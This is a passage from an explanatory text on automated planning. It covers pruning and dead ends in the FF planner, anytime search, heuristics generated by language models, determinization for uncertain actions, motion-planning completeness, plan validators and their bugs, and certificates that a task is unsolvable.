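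FF also prunes its search by considering only "helpful actions", which produce a fact the relaxed plan needs right after its first step. If the rover's map shows twenty sites and the mission covers two, the rover at base could drive to any of the twenty or raise its antenna. Only three of these 21 actions are helpful. In one large scheduling task from the competition, the 637 states that FF examined had a total of 523,030 successors, and FF counted 7,663 of them as helpful.

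The rule can discard every solution. Hoffmann and Nebel show this with an abstract example, adapted here to a rover. The rover must end up with both its heater and its camera on, and the heater is already on. Main power can run only one of them, so switching the camera on from main power shuts off the heater. A two-step plan works: connect the camera to the battery, then switch it on from there. But when delete effects are ignored, switching the camera on from main power appears to reach the goal in one step, so connecting the battery is not a helpful action. FF switches the camera on from main power, and the heater goes off. It can then switch the heater back on, which shuts off the camera. Neither state has a lower estimate than the other, so enforced hill-climbing fails.

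On the tasks that Hoffmann and Nebel used while developing FF, the pruning rule never stopped enforced hill-climbing from solving a task it could otherwise solve. They later switched parts of FF on and off over 20 families of tasks, leaving out the complete search that FF normally falls back on. In the scheduling family, adding the rule to the rest of FF cut the average running time from 141 seconds to 14. The development tasks did not include Briefcaseworld, in which a briefcase carries objects between places. All four versions with the rule averaged 150 seconds there, which was both the time limit and the time recorded for an unsolved task, so they solved nothing. One version without the rule averaged under six seconds. The likely reason is that taking an object out of the briefcase never looks helpful when delete effects are ignored, because in the relaxed problem an object that has once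 been at its destination stays there for good. A pruning rule that has done no harm in testing may therefore fail completely on a new kind of mission.

Enforced hill-climbing can also get stuck in dead ends, because it never takes back a step. Suppose the rover is at A with its antenna up, has photographed A, and has charge for two more drives. It should drive to B and then home. FF's estimate is five steps: one drive to B, one photograph, two transmissions and one drive home. Driving to B lowers the estimate to four, but so does driving home, because home is a goal and the rover can still get to B in the relaxed problem. In the real problem, the rover would then have charge for only one more drive, so it could reach B but not return. The estimate doesn't reflect this, because using up charge is a delete effect. If FF evaluates the drive home first, it commits to it.

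Without pruning, enforced hill-climbing always finds a plan on tasks that have no dead ends. Deciding whether a task has any is as hard as planning, so FF doesn't check. It runs enforced hill-climbing first. If that search fails, it tends to fail quickly, and FF then starts from scratch with an unpruned greedy best-first search, which is complete.

The fallback worked well on Freecell, a solitaire card game in which a player can easily run out of moves. FF solved four of the five full-sized games, and no other planner in the competition solved any. FF did less well on Mystery, a transport domain in which vehicles run out of fuel. Another planner, Unpop, solved four Mystery tasks that FF couldn't, and on the larger ones FF's complete search ran out of memory.

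### Searching against a deadline

If A* has to stop after two expansions in the first graph, it returns nothing, even though it already has a route costing 11 in memory. An anytime algorithm would return that route. Once it has found a first plan, it can be interrupted at any time and still return an answer, which improves the longer it runs.

Hansen and Zhou turned weighted A* into an anytime algorithm by letting it continue searching after it finds its first solution. The algorithm keeps the best route found so far and discards any state whose unweighted score, $g + h$, is at least the cost of that route. If the heuristic is admissible, such a state can't lead to a cheaper route, so discarding it doesn't make the final solution worse.

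In the graph, with a weight of 3, the algorithm has found the route costing 11 after two expansions. The only open state is B, whose unweighted score is 6, so no route can cost less than 6, and the route already found costs at most 5 more than the best one. A rover that had to leave at this point would have a route and a bound on its excess cost. With one more expansion, the algorithm finds the route costing 6 and has no open states left, which proves that 6 is optimal. An inadmissible heuristic would invalidate both the bound and the proof. If h(B) were 9, for example, the algorithm would discard B and report 11 as optimal.

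Hansen and Zhou tested the method with a weight of 2 on eight competition tasks that plain A* could also solve. On six of them, it found an optimal plan within the first 15% of its expansions and used the rest to prove that no better plan existed. A rover could have stopped early on those tasks with an optimal plan, but without proof that it was optimal. On an elevator task, however, the method found no plan until late in the search, and found the optimal one only after 98.6% of its expansions.

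Raising the weight to 10 brought the elevator figure down to 21%, but a higher weight did worse on the Freecell task. The algorithm found an optimal plan after 1.7% of its expansions with a weight of 2, but when the weight was 5 it ran out of memory before finding any plan. A rover short on time therefore cannot count on a high weight to help. Hansen and Zhou concluded that choosing a weight takes some trial and error. Engineers can do that before a mission, but a rover facing a deadline cannot.

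Later algorithms depend less on the choice of weight. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) describes the progression from Anytime Repairing A*, which lowers the weight each time it finds a solution, to methods that need no tuned weight. LAMA, an anytime planner for PDDL tasks that *GenePlan* (2026) uses as a baseline, keeps looking for better plans until it reaches a time limit. None of these methods guarantees a first plan before the deadline.

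### Heuristics written by language models

FF's heuristic works on any domain model. A heuristic written for one domain can be much better informed, but until recently an expert had to design it. Language models can now design such heuristics cheaply.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave a language model a PDDL description of a planning domain, two example tasks, and sample heuristics for other domains. For each domain, they asked it 25 times for a heuristic in Python, ran all 25 in greedy best-first search on training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most. With DeepSeek R1, the chosen heuristics solved 373 of 720 test tasks in eight domains. In the same planner, FF's heuristic solved 243, and breadth-first search, which uses no heuristic, solved 120. The 200 candidates cost about six dollars to generate.

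Nobody had proved anything about these heuristics, and some were poor. A smaller model's heuristics solved only 214 tasks, fewer than FF's heuristic did. Yet every plan found with them was valid, because a heuristic only returns a number for each state. The search applies the actions, adding a step only if its preconditions in the domain model hold, and reports success only when the state contains every goal. Suppose a poor heuristic gives its best score to a state in which the rover is at home with no pictures. The search examines that state early, finds that the goals don't hold, and goes on to the next one, so the bad score wastes some time but doesn't produce a false plan.

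However, the search must do the goal test itself. FF's enforced hill-climbing stops when the estimate reaches zero, which is safe only because FF's estimate is zero in goal states and nowhere else. If a language model's heuristic were used in that loop and returned zero for a non-goal state, the planner would return a plan that didn't reach the goal. The heuristic program must also not change the state it reads.

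In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) measured how much effort bad heuristics waste in numeric planning, where states contain quantities such as fuel levels. Engineers wrote each domain as a Rust program, and a language model wrote heuristics for it, also in Rust. Of the heuristics that GPT-4.1 wrote, 30% didn't compile, another 30% let the search run out of memory, about 4% crashed or timed out, and about 36% led to a plan. For the PDDL tasks, a separate program, VAL, checked each plan against the original domain model.

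Even with that failure rate, the method did well, because the system could discard a bad heuristic and generate another. It solved 247 of 360 competition tasks when allowed up to ten heuristics within ten minutes, including the time the model took to write them. The best single conventional planner solved 217. A combination of six conventional heuristics solved 295, but its designers had picked those six based on their results on the same tasks.

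More elaborate heuristics weren't always better. In one purchasing domain, Anthropic's models wrote shortest-path algorithms into their heuristics about half the time. Each estimate took so long that the search timed out after a few thousand expansions, even on medium-sized tasks. Searches using plain grid distances solved 16 of the 20 tasks.

Ordering states by their heuristic estimates is also harder to justify in numeric planning, where quantities without an upper limit can make the state space infinite. A greedy search may then follow an endless branch whose estimates keep falling and never return to the branch that contains the plan. The search is complete only if it eventually expands every state on its list.

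A heuristic can also cause unintended pruning, because many planners treat a value of infinity as a dead end and discard the state. If the heuristic wrongly returns infinity, the planner may miss the only plan, although it still can't return an invalid one. Corrêa and colleagues therefore prompted for heuristics that give every solvable state a finite value. In a domain where a worker needs a spanner for each nut, the heuristic they selected added a large number to the estimate when there were too few spanners. If it added this penalty by mistake, the search would still come back to the state later.

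Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, had language models write heuristics for arbitrary domains. They kept a population of C++ programs, asked the models to rewrite the better ones, and scored the results by how many tasks they solved and how fast. The best program solved 368 of 720 test tasks, against 352 for the strongest of 19 hand-designed heuristics. It was a variant of FF's heuristic, which the models had evidently memorised. Gestrin and Seipp write that their programs inherit the completeness of the underlying search. Two of the four programs they describe in detail can report a state as a dead end, and for those two the claim holds only if every such report is correct.

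In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) used simple hill-climbing instead of a complete search, so they relied on the heuristic alone. Hill-climbing moves to a neighbouring state with a lower estimate, keeps no list of alternatives, and fails if no neighbour has a lower estimate. For this to work, the heuristic must be what they call direct, meaning that every state the search can reach by improving steps has a further improving step, and none of those steps leads into a dead end.

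Their system checks this property on training tasks. When it finds a violation, it sends the language model the state, its estimate and its neighbours' estimates, and prompts it for a new heuristic. One early heuristic failed on a small block-stacking task in which two blocks, each on top of another, have to change places. It gave the starting state an estimate of 4 and both possible next states 5, so hill-climbing couldn't move. The repaired version accounted for each block being in the other's way and gave the starting state 6, the exact number of steps needed. The next states still had 5, so the search could proceed.

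With the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, the repaired heuristics solved an average of 623 of 900 test tasks, and the repair loop needed an average of 3.4 candidates per domain. The earlier method, which writes 25 candidates and keeps the best, solved 573 with the same model and greedy best-first search. FF's heuristic solved 298 tasks with greedy best-first search but only 30 with simple hill-climbing, so the choice of search method can matter far more than the choice of heuristic.

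Pereira and colleagues checked the property only on small training tasks and had no proof that it would hold on larger ones. In 2,700 test runs, hill-climbing got stuck once, and all the other failures were timeouts. This is strong evidence for the ten domains used in training, but the runs didn't test any others. FF's pruning rule also looked harmless until Hoffmann and Nebel tried it on a new domain.

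Plan quality also suffers. In Miconic, a domain about lifts and passengers, Corrêa and colleagues' heuristics produced longer plans than FF as the tasks got larger, with some reaching 1,500 steps. The heuristics they describe in detail can overestimate the distance to the goal, so even A* couldn't guarantee an optimal plan with them. Testing can't establish that a heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates, because this has to hold in every state of every task. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model write each heuristic together with a computer-checked proof that it is admissible.

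## Simplified models and partial inference

A poor search heuristic can slow a planner down or make it miss a plan, but the plans it returns are still valid. FF, for example, ignores delete effects only while it computes an estimate. If it returned its relaxed plan as the answer, the rover would drive from base to A and then try to drive from base to B, although it had already left base.

Some planners return the solution to a simplified problem because solving the real one would take too long. Their answers follow from the simplified knowledge but may not follow from the original knowledge, so these planners can be unsound as well as incomplete.

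### Treating likely outcomes as certain

Suppose the rover has a ten-step plan and each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others. A planner that treats every step as certain will report that the plan reaches the goal. The chance that all ten steps work is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

How much this matters depends on what a failed step does. If it changes nothing, the rover can repeat the step until it works. Each step then takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, so the shortcut only lengthens the whole plan from 10 attempts to about 11. If any failure would wreck the rover, it cannot retry, and its chance of success stays at 35%.

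*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner that first rewrites the domain model so that every action has one certain outcome, a step called determinization. The rewritten model contains no probabilities, so the planner FF can use its fast heuristics on it. FF makes a plan with this model, and the machine follows it until reaching a state outside the plan. FF then plans again from that state.

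This simple method, FF-Replan, won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, where most of the other entrants reasoned explicitly about probabilities. A server simulated the world and gave each planner up to 30 trials per problem. The winning version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. In the block-stacking and box-delivery problems, where a failure only wastes time, it succeeded in all 30 trials on 12 of the 14 problems.

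The planner did badly on problems where mistakes were irreversible. In one problem, a car could take a route with spare tyres along the way or a route without any, and a flat tyre with no spare ended the trip. The rewritten model included only the most likely outcome of each drive, which was no flat tyre, so the planner did not favour the route with spares. The car arrived in 7 of 30 trials, compared with all 30 using another entrant's planner.

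Determinization can also remove every solution. In a travel problem, each journey ended with an action that rarely worked, so the traveller had to keep repeating it. The rewritten model kept only the action's most likely outcome, which was failure, so it contained no way to arrive, and FF-Replan failed all 30 trials. Yoon and colleagues later tested a version that turns every possible outcome into a separate action, which lets the planner pick whichever outcome leads to the goal. This version succeeded in all 30 trials of the travel problem, but still in only 7 of the tyre problem, because it planned as if the driver could choose not to get a flat tyre.

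The newer version, which nobody had entered in the 2006 competition, had a higher success rate on that year's problems than the official winner in eight of nine domains. Yoon and colleagues attributed this to most of the problems not testing the full difficulty of planning with uncertain outcomes. Many of the tyre problems needed no careful choice of route, and the planner appears to have succeeded by chance on some of the others.

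In 2007, Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux identified the conditions under which replanning does worse than planning with probabilities. As the blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarizes them, there must be more than one way to the goal, the choice of action must affect which way the machine goes, and there must be a dead end that a better choice would make less likely. *Climber* (Thiébaux and Little, 2008) gives a very small domain model that meets all these conditions. Somebody is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. Climbing down without it takes one step and carries a 40% chance of death. Calling for help and then using the ladder takes two steps and always works. Both versions of FF-Replan choose the climb because it is the shorter plan, and replanning cannot help after a fatal fall.

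One remedy is to give each outcome a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is its probability. The plan with the lowest total penalty then follows the most likely single course of events. The climb has a penalty of 0.51 and the ladder has none, so the planner chooses the ladder. But this method still judges each course of events separately. Suppose a rover can take a ridge, where it has a 60% chance of getting through, or a valley, where it is equally likely to end up on the left or right of a boulder field and can reach the goal from either side. The valley always works, but each of its two courses of events has a probability of only 50%, so the planner chooses the ridge.

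*Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a planner that prepares for a limited number of unlikely outcomes. It uses the full set of outcomes and probabilities until $k$ unlikely outcomes have occurred, then assumes there will be no more. With $k = 0$ and one likely outcome per action, this is the original FF-Replan. With $k = 1$, the planner accounts for one flat tyre, so it has a reason to choose the route with spares. It would still fail to account for a second flat tyre on a route with only one spare.

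FF-Replan is still used because it needs little computation, the reason *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (2025) gives for choosing it for a mobile robot. *POrTAL* (2025), whose planner borrows the idea of determinization, points out that replanning can waste effort even when nothing irreversible happens. For example, a robot looking for a cup goes to the desk, where the cup is most likely to be. If the cup isn't there, the robot has to go back to the kitchen table, which it could have checked on the way.

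### Coarse maps and time steps

Suppose the rover's map divides the ground into squares one metre wide, and two boulders stand 80 centimetres apart. The rover is 60 centimetres wide, so it would fit between them. If the map marks a square as blocked whenever it contains any rock, the planner misses this route, because no square fits between the boulders. If the map instead marks a square as free whenever its centre is clear, it can leave out a rock near the corner of a square, and the planner may return a route that runs into the rock.

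A finer grid reduces both errors but takes more computation. On flat ground, halving the width of the squares quadruples their number. For a robot arm with six joints, each cell covers a range of angles for every joint, so halving the ranges gives 64 times as many cells. If each joint can turn a full circle, a grid with one-degree steps has about 2 × 10¹⁵ cells.

Many motion planners therefore sample configurations at random instead of using a grid. For an arm, a configuration is a list of all the joint angles. The planner discards configurations in which the robot would hit something and connects nearby ones with short motions. It stops when a chain of these motions links the start to the goal.

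The planner also has to check the motions between samples, usually at fixed intervals. LaValle (2020), in *Checking a Path Segment*, warns that if the interval is too large, the robot could jump through a thin obstacle. A gripper finger 2 centimetres thick overlaps a 1-centimetre metal sheet for only 3 centimetres of its travel, so a planner that checks every 5 centimetres can miss the collision. A sound check uses distances, because if the robot is at least a distance $d$ from every obstacle and no point on it travels further than $d$, the whole motion is safe. A rotating arm 1 metre long with 5 centimetres of clearance can turn 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, before the next check. LaValle notes that some applications avoid such methods because they are harder to program and often slower.

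LaValle's *Notions of completeness* (2020) defines what different motion planners guarantee. A complete planner always reports correctly in finite time whether a path exists. A resolution-complete planner covers the space ever more densely in a fixed pattern and finds a path in finite time if one exists. A probabilistically complete planner uses random samples, and its probability of finding an existing path approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. If no path exists, the two weaker kinds may run forever.

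More samples don't solve this problem. Suppose the only route goes through a narrow passage that takes up a fraction $p$ of the space, and the planner needs at least one sample inside it. The chance that $n$ samples all miss the passage is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, a million samples all miss the passage 37% of the time. Because $p$ is unknown and a passage can be arbitrarily small, no number of failed samples proves that there is no path. In practice the planner stops at a time limit, but *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) points out that reaching the limit does not guarantee that the task is infeasible. A robot often needs a definite answer, because if there is no path to a tool, it has to move an obstacle or choose another task.

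A planner can report that no wide enough path exists if its designers specify how narrow a gap it may ignore. Tsao, Solovey and Pavone (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Probabilistic Roadmaps via ε-nets*, calculate how many well-placed samples a planner needs to find a path whenever one exists with at least a given clearance. If the planner then finds nothing, no path with that much clearance exists, though a tighter one might.

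Zhang, Chiang and Yap (2024), in *Theory and Explicit Design of a Path Planner for an SE(3) Robot*, design a planner that always stops. It examines whole boxes of configurations instead of single points. Given a resolution ε and a constant $K$, it returns a path if the best one has clearance above $K\varepsilon$, reports that there is none if the best clearance is below $\varepsilon/K$, and may do either in between. For their robot, a flat triangle that moves freely in space, $K$ is about 18.3. With a resolution of 1 centimetre, the planner is certain to return a path if the best one has more than 18.3 centimetres of clearance, and certain to report none if the best has less than about half a millimetre. Any path it returns avoids all the obstacles. Earlier planners of this type, for simpler robots, matched or beat sampling planners in experiments.

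Another approach is to run a second program that looks for a proof that no path exists. *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (Li and Dantam, 2024) pairs a sampling planner with a program that tries to build a closed surface between the start and the goal, consisting entirely of configurations in which the robot hits something. Any path would have to cross this surface, so building it proves that no path exists. Li and Dantam tested the method on arms with five and six joints.

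In *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026) trace the boundaries of the obstacles instead, which also identifies the objects in the way. Their program took seconds for arms with four joints and under four minutes for arms with five. However, it can miss a narrow passage if the tracing is too coarse, so its findings that no path exists also depend on the resolution.

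### Approximating knowledge from both sides

In logical inference, a system can approximate its knowledge and still keep track of which answers are certain. The lunar robot from earlier, for example, knows that a spare part is in locker 1 or locker 2. To save computation, designers can exclude statements like this from the robot's language or use an inference mechanism that misses some conclusions. In *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation*, Selman and Kautz (1996) object that the first option is often too restrictive and that the second leaves people unsure what the system can infer.

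Their own method keeps the original knowledge and adds two approximations of it, both written in Horn clauses. A Horn clause is an "or" statement in which at most one part is not negated. For example, "not a, or b", which means "if a, then b", is a Horn clause, but "a or b" is not, because neither part is negated. Inference with Horn clauses is fast, taking time proportional to the size of the knowledge.

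One approximation, the upper bound, is weaker than the original knowledge, and the other, the lower bound, is stronger:

$$\text{lower bound} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{original} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{upper bound}.$$

If a statement follows from the upper bound, it also follows from the original, so the system can safely answer "yes". If it does not follow from the lower bound, it cannot follow from the original, so the system can safely answer "no", meaning that the statement doesn't follow, not that it is false. In all other cases the system answers "unknown".

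Both "a" and "b" are lower bounds for "a or b", but its best Horn upper bound excludes nothing. If a Horn formula allows two situations, it must also allow the one in which only the facts common to both are true. An upper bound must allow a alone and b alone, because "a or b" does. These have no facts in common, so the bound must also allow the situation in which neither is true, the only one that "a or b" excludes.

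The upper bound becomes useful when the robot knows where the lockers are. Let a mean that the part is in locker 1, b that it is in locker 2, and c that it is in the storeroom. Both lockers are in the storeroom, so the robot also knows "if a, then c" and "if b, then c". The upper bound is now "c", and a lower bound is "a and c".

| Statement | Follows from upper bound | Follows from lower bound | System's answer | Exact answer |
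|---|---|---|---|---|
| c: in the storeroom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| b: in locker 2 | No | No | No | No |
| a: in locker 1 | No | Yes | Unknown | No |
| a or b: in one of the lockers | No | Yes | Unknown | Yes |

None of the system's answers is wrong. It would lose soundness only if it guessed, as the last two rows show. If it replaced "unknown" with yes, it would conclude that the part is in locker 1, and the robot might start a repair and find that locker empty. If it replaced "unknown" with no, it would lose the knowledge that the part is in one of the lockers, and might call off a repair that was possible. The system can avoid guessing by running exact inference on the unresolved questions, which saves time as long as there aren't many of them.

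The bounds are also slow to adapt. Gogic, Papadimitriou and Sideri (1998), in *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge*, criticise the scheme for being static. If the robot opens locker 1 and finds it empty, exact inference would let it conclude that the part is in locker 2. If it only adds the new fact to both bounds, the upper bound still doesn't imply locker 2. The lower bound now contradicts itself, and since everything follows from a contradiction, the system can no longer answer no. It hasn't given a wrong answer, but it needs new bounds before it can conclude that the part is in locker 2.

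### Language models as planners

A language model can also write the whole plan itself, instead of a heuristic for a search procedure. Nothing then ensures that each action is applicable, and Pereira and colleagues note that this loses all guarantees of soundness. Planning this way also loses completeness.

Even so, the plans have become much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The largest block-stacking tasks had 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and could not use tools. A separate program checked every plan, and only valid plans counted. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

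| Planner or model | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (conventional) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 scored about as well as LAMA in 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, outscored the two competition winners. Scores have risen so fast with each generation of models that any such ranking is soon out of date.

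For the right-hand column, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, but every language model that had solved any tasks solved fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. It often identified a familiar domain from its structure, so memory may have helped, but it never identified four of the domains, and it solved only seven fewer tasks in those.

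The totals don't show the large differences between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in a domain about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In the planetary rover domain, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. The language models also used far more computation. The conventional planners typically solved a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run.

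Language models' use of names could help when the domain model is wrong, as when it lacked the rover's antenna precondition. A language model that reads the words "transmit" and "raise-antenna" might include the missing step because it has learned something about radios from other texts. But it might instead add a step that makes sense for most rovers and damages this one, and the plan alone doesn't show whether an added step is correct or harmful.

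### When the system can notice a problem

Horn approximations show whether each answer is certain before the robot acts, which is earlier than the other methods do. If an answer is "unknown", the system can run exact inference.

If a sampling planner's collision checks are sound, a robot can rely on any path the planner finds. If the planner runs out of time, it can report that a path may still exist. With a coarse grid or widely spaced checks, however, the planner can return a path that goes through an obstacle without anything to distinguish it from a valid one, and the robot may not detect the error until it collides.

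A planner that ignores unlikely outcomes usually detects a problem only when the rover reaches a state that the plan did not predict. This is early enough if the rover can recover from that state. If it can't, the planner has to check for such states before the rover moves, using the probabilities that determinization discarded. Yoon and colleagues tried this by simulating each possible next action many times, using FF-Replan to choose the actions after it. In a domain where blocks can explode, this did significantly better than FF-Replan alone.

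A language model's plan can look just as convincing when one of its steps is impossible, so a separate program has to check each step against the domain model before the rover carries it out.

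## Checking plans and proving heuristics

Checking a plan usually takes far less work than finding one, because the checker doesn't have to search. It starts from the initial state and, for each action in turn, tests whether the preconditions hold in the current state and then applies the effects. After the last action, it tests whether the goals hold. This takes time proportional to the length of the plan and the size of its actions.

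With the corrected domain model, the rover's shortest plan for photographing twenty sites has 62 steps. These steps have 81 preconditions in total, and the mission has 21 goals, so a checker looks up 102 facts. A planner that tried every state might have to examine 146 billion states. Checking loses this advantage when the plan is enormous. A computer checking a million steps a second would need more than 36,000 years to check the plan that turns on sixty switches.

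### A rover plan, step by step

Suppose the rover has to photograph only site A, transmit the picture and return to base. A buggy planner or a language model proposes a four-step plan. The checker uses the corrected domain model, in which transmitting requires a raised antenna.

| Step | State before the step | Preconditions | Do they hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive(base, A) | at(base) | at(base) | Yes |
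| photograph(A) | at(A) | at(A) | Yes |
| transmit(A) | at(A), picture(A) | picture(A), antenna-raised | No, antenna-raised is missing |
| drive(A, base) | – | – | Not checked |

The plan is invalid. If the rover raises its antenna before transmitting, all five steps are applicable and the last state contains both goals, sent(A) and at(base), so the new plan is valid.

The best-known program for such checks is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe in *VAL*. They developed it for the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. Howey and Long (2003) explain in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* that an automatic checker became possible once the competition had a written definition of what its version of PDDL meant. Without that definition, two planners could each be sound by their own designers' definitions, yet the same plan could be valid under one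 definition and invalid under the other.

VAL also gives advice on repairing a plan. For the plan above, it would advise making antenna-raised true before the third step. It doesn't generally choose an action to do this, because choosing one can be as hard as planning. But when only one action could help, as here, Howey and colleagues made the repair automatically.

VAL was used to help people plan operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charge had to stay above a minimum at every moment. Checking the charge only at the start and end of an activity can miss a drop in between. For example, the quantity $t^4 - 3t + 1$ is 1 at time 0 and 73 at time 3, but −1 at time 1. VAL therefore has to check whether the curve crosses the limit at any point during the activity. It can do this only for certain kinds of curve, so its designers had to restrict the equations allowed in a domain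 model.

### Faults in the checker

A checker is usually simpler than a planner, but it can still have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that the checker VAL could confuse two different facts. If an action required a fact P about the objects OA and OB, VAL accepted the same fact about O and AOB instead, presumably because both pairs of names run together as OAOB. They used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans containing an action with no preconditions, and the rover's raise-antenna is such an action. Neither bug had appeared on the competition's own tasks.

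Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a new validator with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They first defined a valid plan in 50 lines of logic, compared with 224 lines of C++ for the corresponding part of VAL. They then wrote a faster program and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the task is well formed and the plan meets the definition. Readers can therefore learn what the validator accepts from the short definition alone. The validator ran about as fast as VAL on most of the competition tasks. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) extends the approach to actions that take time.

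The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the PDDL files or displays the result, and it can't show that the 50-line definition is correct. Abdulaziz and Lammich tested the definition by proving that it has properties it should have, for example that a well-formed plan never produces a state with undeclared facts.

### When a planner reports that no plan exists

A planner may also report that a task has no plan, which leaves a validator with nothing to check. These reports can be wrong. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023) compared a leading planner with a method they had proved correct and found that the planner sometimes falsely reported that no plan of a given length existed.

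Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, had planners back up such reports with a certificate, which is evidence that a separate program can check. Their certificate describes a set of states with three properties:

- The initial state is in the set.
- No goal state is in the set.
- Every action that is applicable in a state in the set leads to another state in the set.

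The rover starts inside the set and can't leave it, so it can't reach a goal. Such a set exists for every unsolvable task, because the states the rover can reach form one.

For example, no plan exists if transmit requires the misnamed fact antenna-up, which no action makes true. As a certificate, the planner can give the set of all states in which antenna-up and sent(A) are both false. This set contains the initial state. It contains no goal state, because the goal includes sent(A). Driving, photographing and raising the antenna change neither fact. Transmitting would make sent(A) true, but it can't be applied in any of these states because it requires antenna-up. With twenty sites, this short description covers billions of states, but the checker only has to consider each action once.

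A heuristic that ignores delete effects can supply this kind of certificate with little computation. If it can't reach a goal even in the relaxed problem, the facts it failed to reach describe the set. Other certificates have to include every state the planner expanded, so they can be very large. Eriksson and colleagues tested the widely used planner Fast Downward on 702 unsolvable tasks. With one heuristic, the planner proved 212 of them unsolvable within half an hour each. It finished only 136 when it also had to write certificates, and the checker confirmed 123 of those within four hours each. The checker ran out of time on the other 13 and found no certificate to be wrong.

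Later work replaced the single set of states with a proof made of many small steps. Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, found a serious bug in the program that checks these proofs. At one kind of step, the program should test whether one set of actions is contained in another. Because of a wrong variable name, it compared the second set with itself, so the test always passed. The program could therefore accept a false proof that a solvable task was unsolvable. Nicodemus found the bug while writing a replacement in Lean with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

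Faults can also arise before the search. Most planners first replace general actions such as drive(x, y) with specific ones, a step called grounding. A certificate applies only to the grounded task, so if a bug in the grounding program left out raise-antenna, the planner could produce a valid certificate for the wrong task. Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, call this a trust gap. They built a grounding program for first-order logic that records every rewriting step for an independent checker. According to Nicodemus, the existing checkers for unsolvable planning tasks still rely on Fast Downward to do the grounding correctly.

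A certificate can also show that a plan is optimal. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of pairs, each made up of a state and the cost of reaching it, that the planner can't leave. If the set contains the initial state at cost 0 and no goal state at a cost below 5, then every plan costs at least 5, so a valid plan that costs 5 is optimal. *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, June 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that this reasoning is sound. AI models wrote the formal proofs, and Claude Fable 5 did the later part with little human guidance.

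### Unreliable proposals and reliable checks

With a sound checker, engineers can use a planner that they don't trust. For example, a language model can generate a plan, which the system returns only if VAL or a verified validator accepts it. This system is sound, because every plan it returns is valid according to the domain model. It isn't complete, because the language model may never generate a valid plan even when one exists.

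More attempts help if the model has some chance of success. If one proposal in three is valid and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten in a row fail is

$$(2/3)^{10} \approx 0.017.$$

In practice the attempts may not be independent, since a model that has misread the task can make the same mistake ten times. VAL's advice on the failed step gives the model a specific error to correct. Even if VAL rejects every proposal, the task may still be solvable, and proving that it isn't would take a certificate.

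The system also guarantees only what the checker tests. VAL would accept a plan in which the rover drove back and forth between two sites a hundred times before going home. To guarantee the shortest plan, the system needs either a certificate for each task or a search method that always finds an optimal plan, such as A* with an admissible heuristic.

### Proving that a heuristic is admissible

In LeanPlan, a language model writes each heuristic and its proof. Pereira and colleagues wrote the planner in Lean too, so the proof is about the same code that runs during the search. Each domain needs only one heuristic and one proof, which work for every later task that meets the proof's assumptions.

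Admissibility is hard to prove directly, because the true remaining cost depends on every possible plan. LeanPlan instead requires proofs of two properties that concern only one state or one action at a time. The heuristic must be zero in every goal state, and no action may lower it by more than the action's cost. For an action $a$ that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ and costs $c(a)$, the second property is

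$$h(s) \le c(a) + h(s').$$

Take any plan that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ with action costs $c_1, \dots, c_n$. Applying the inequality at each step gives

$$h(s_0) \le c_1 + h(s_1) \le c_1 + c_2 + h(s_2) \le \dots \le c_1 + \dots + c_n + h(s_n).$$

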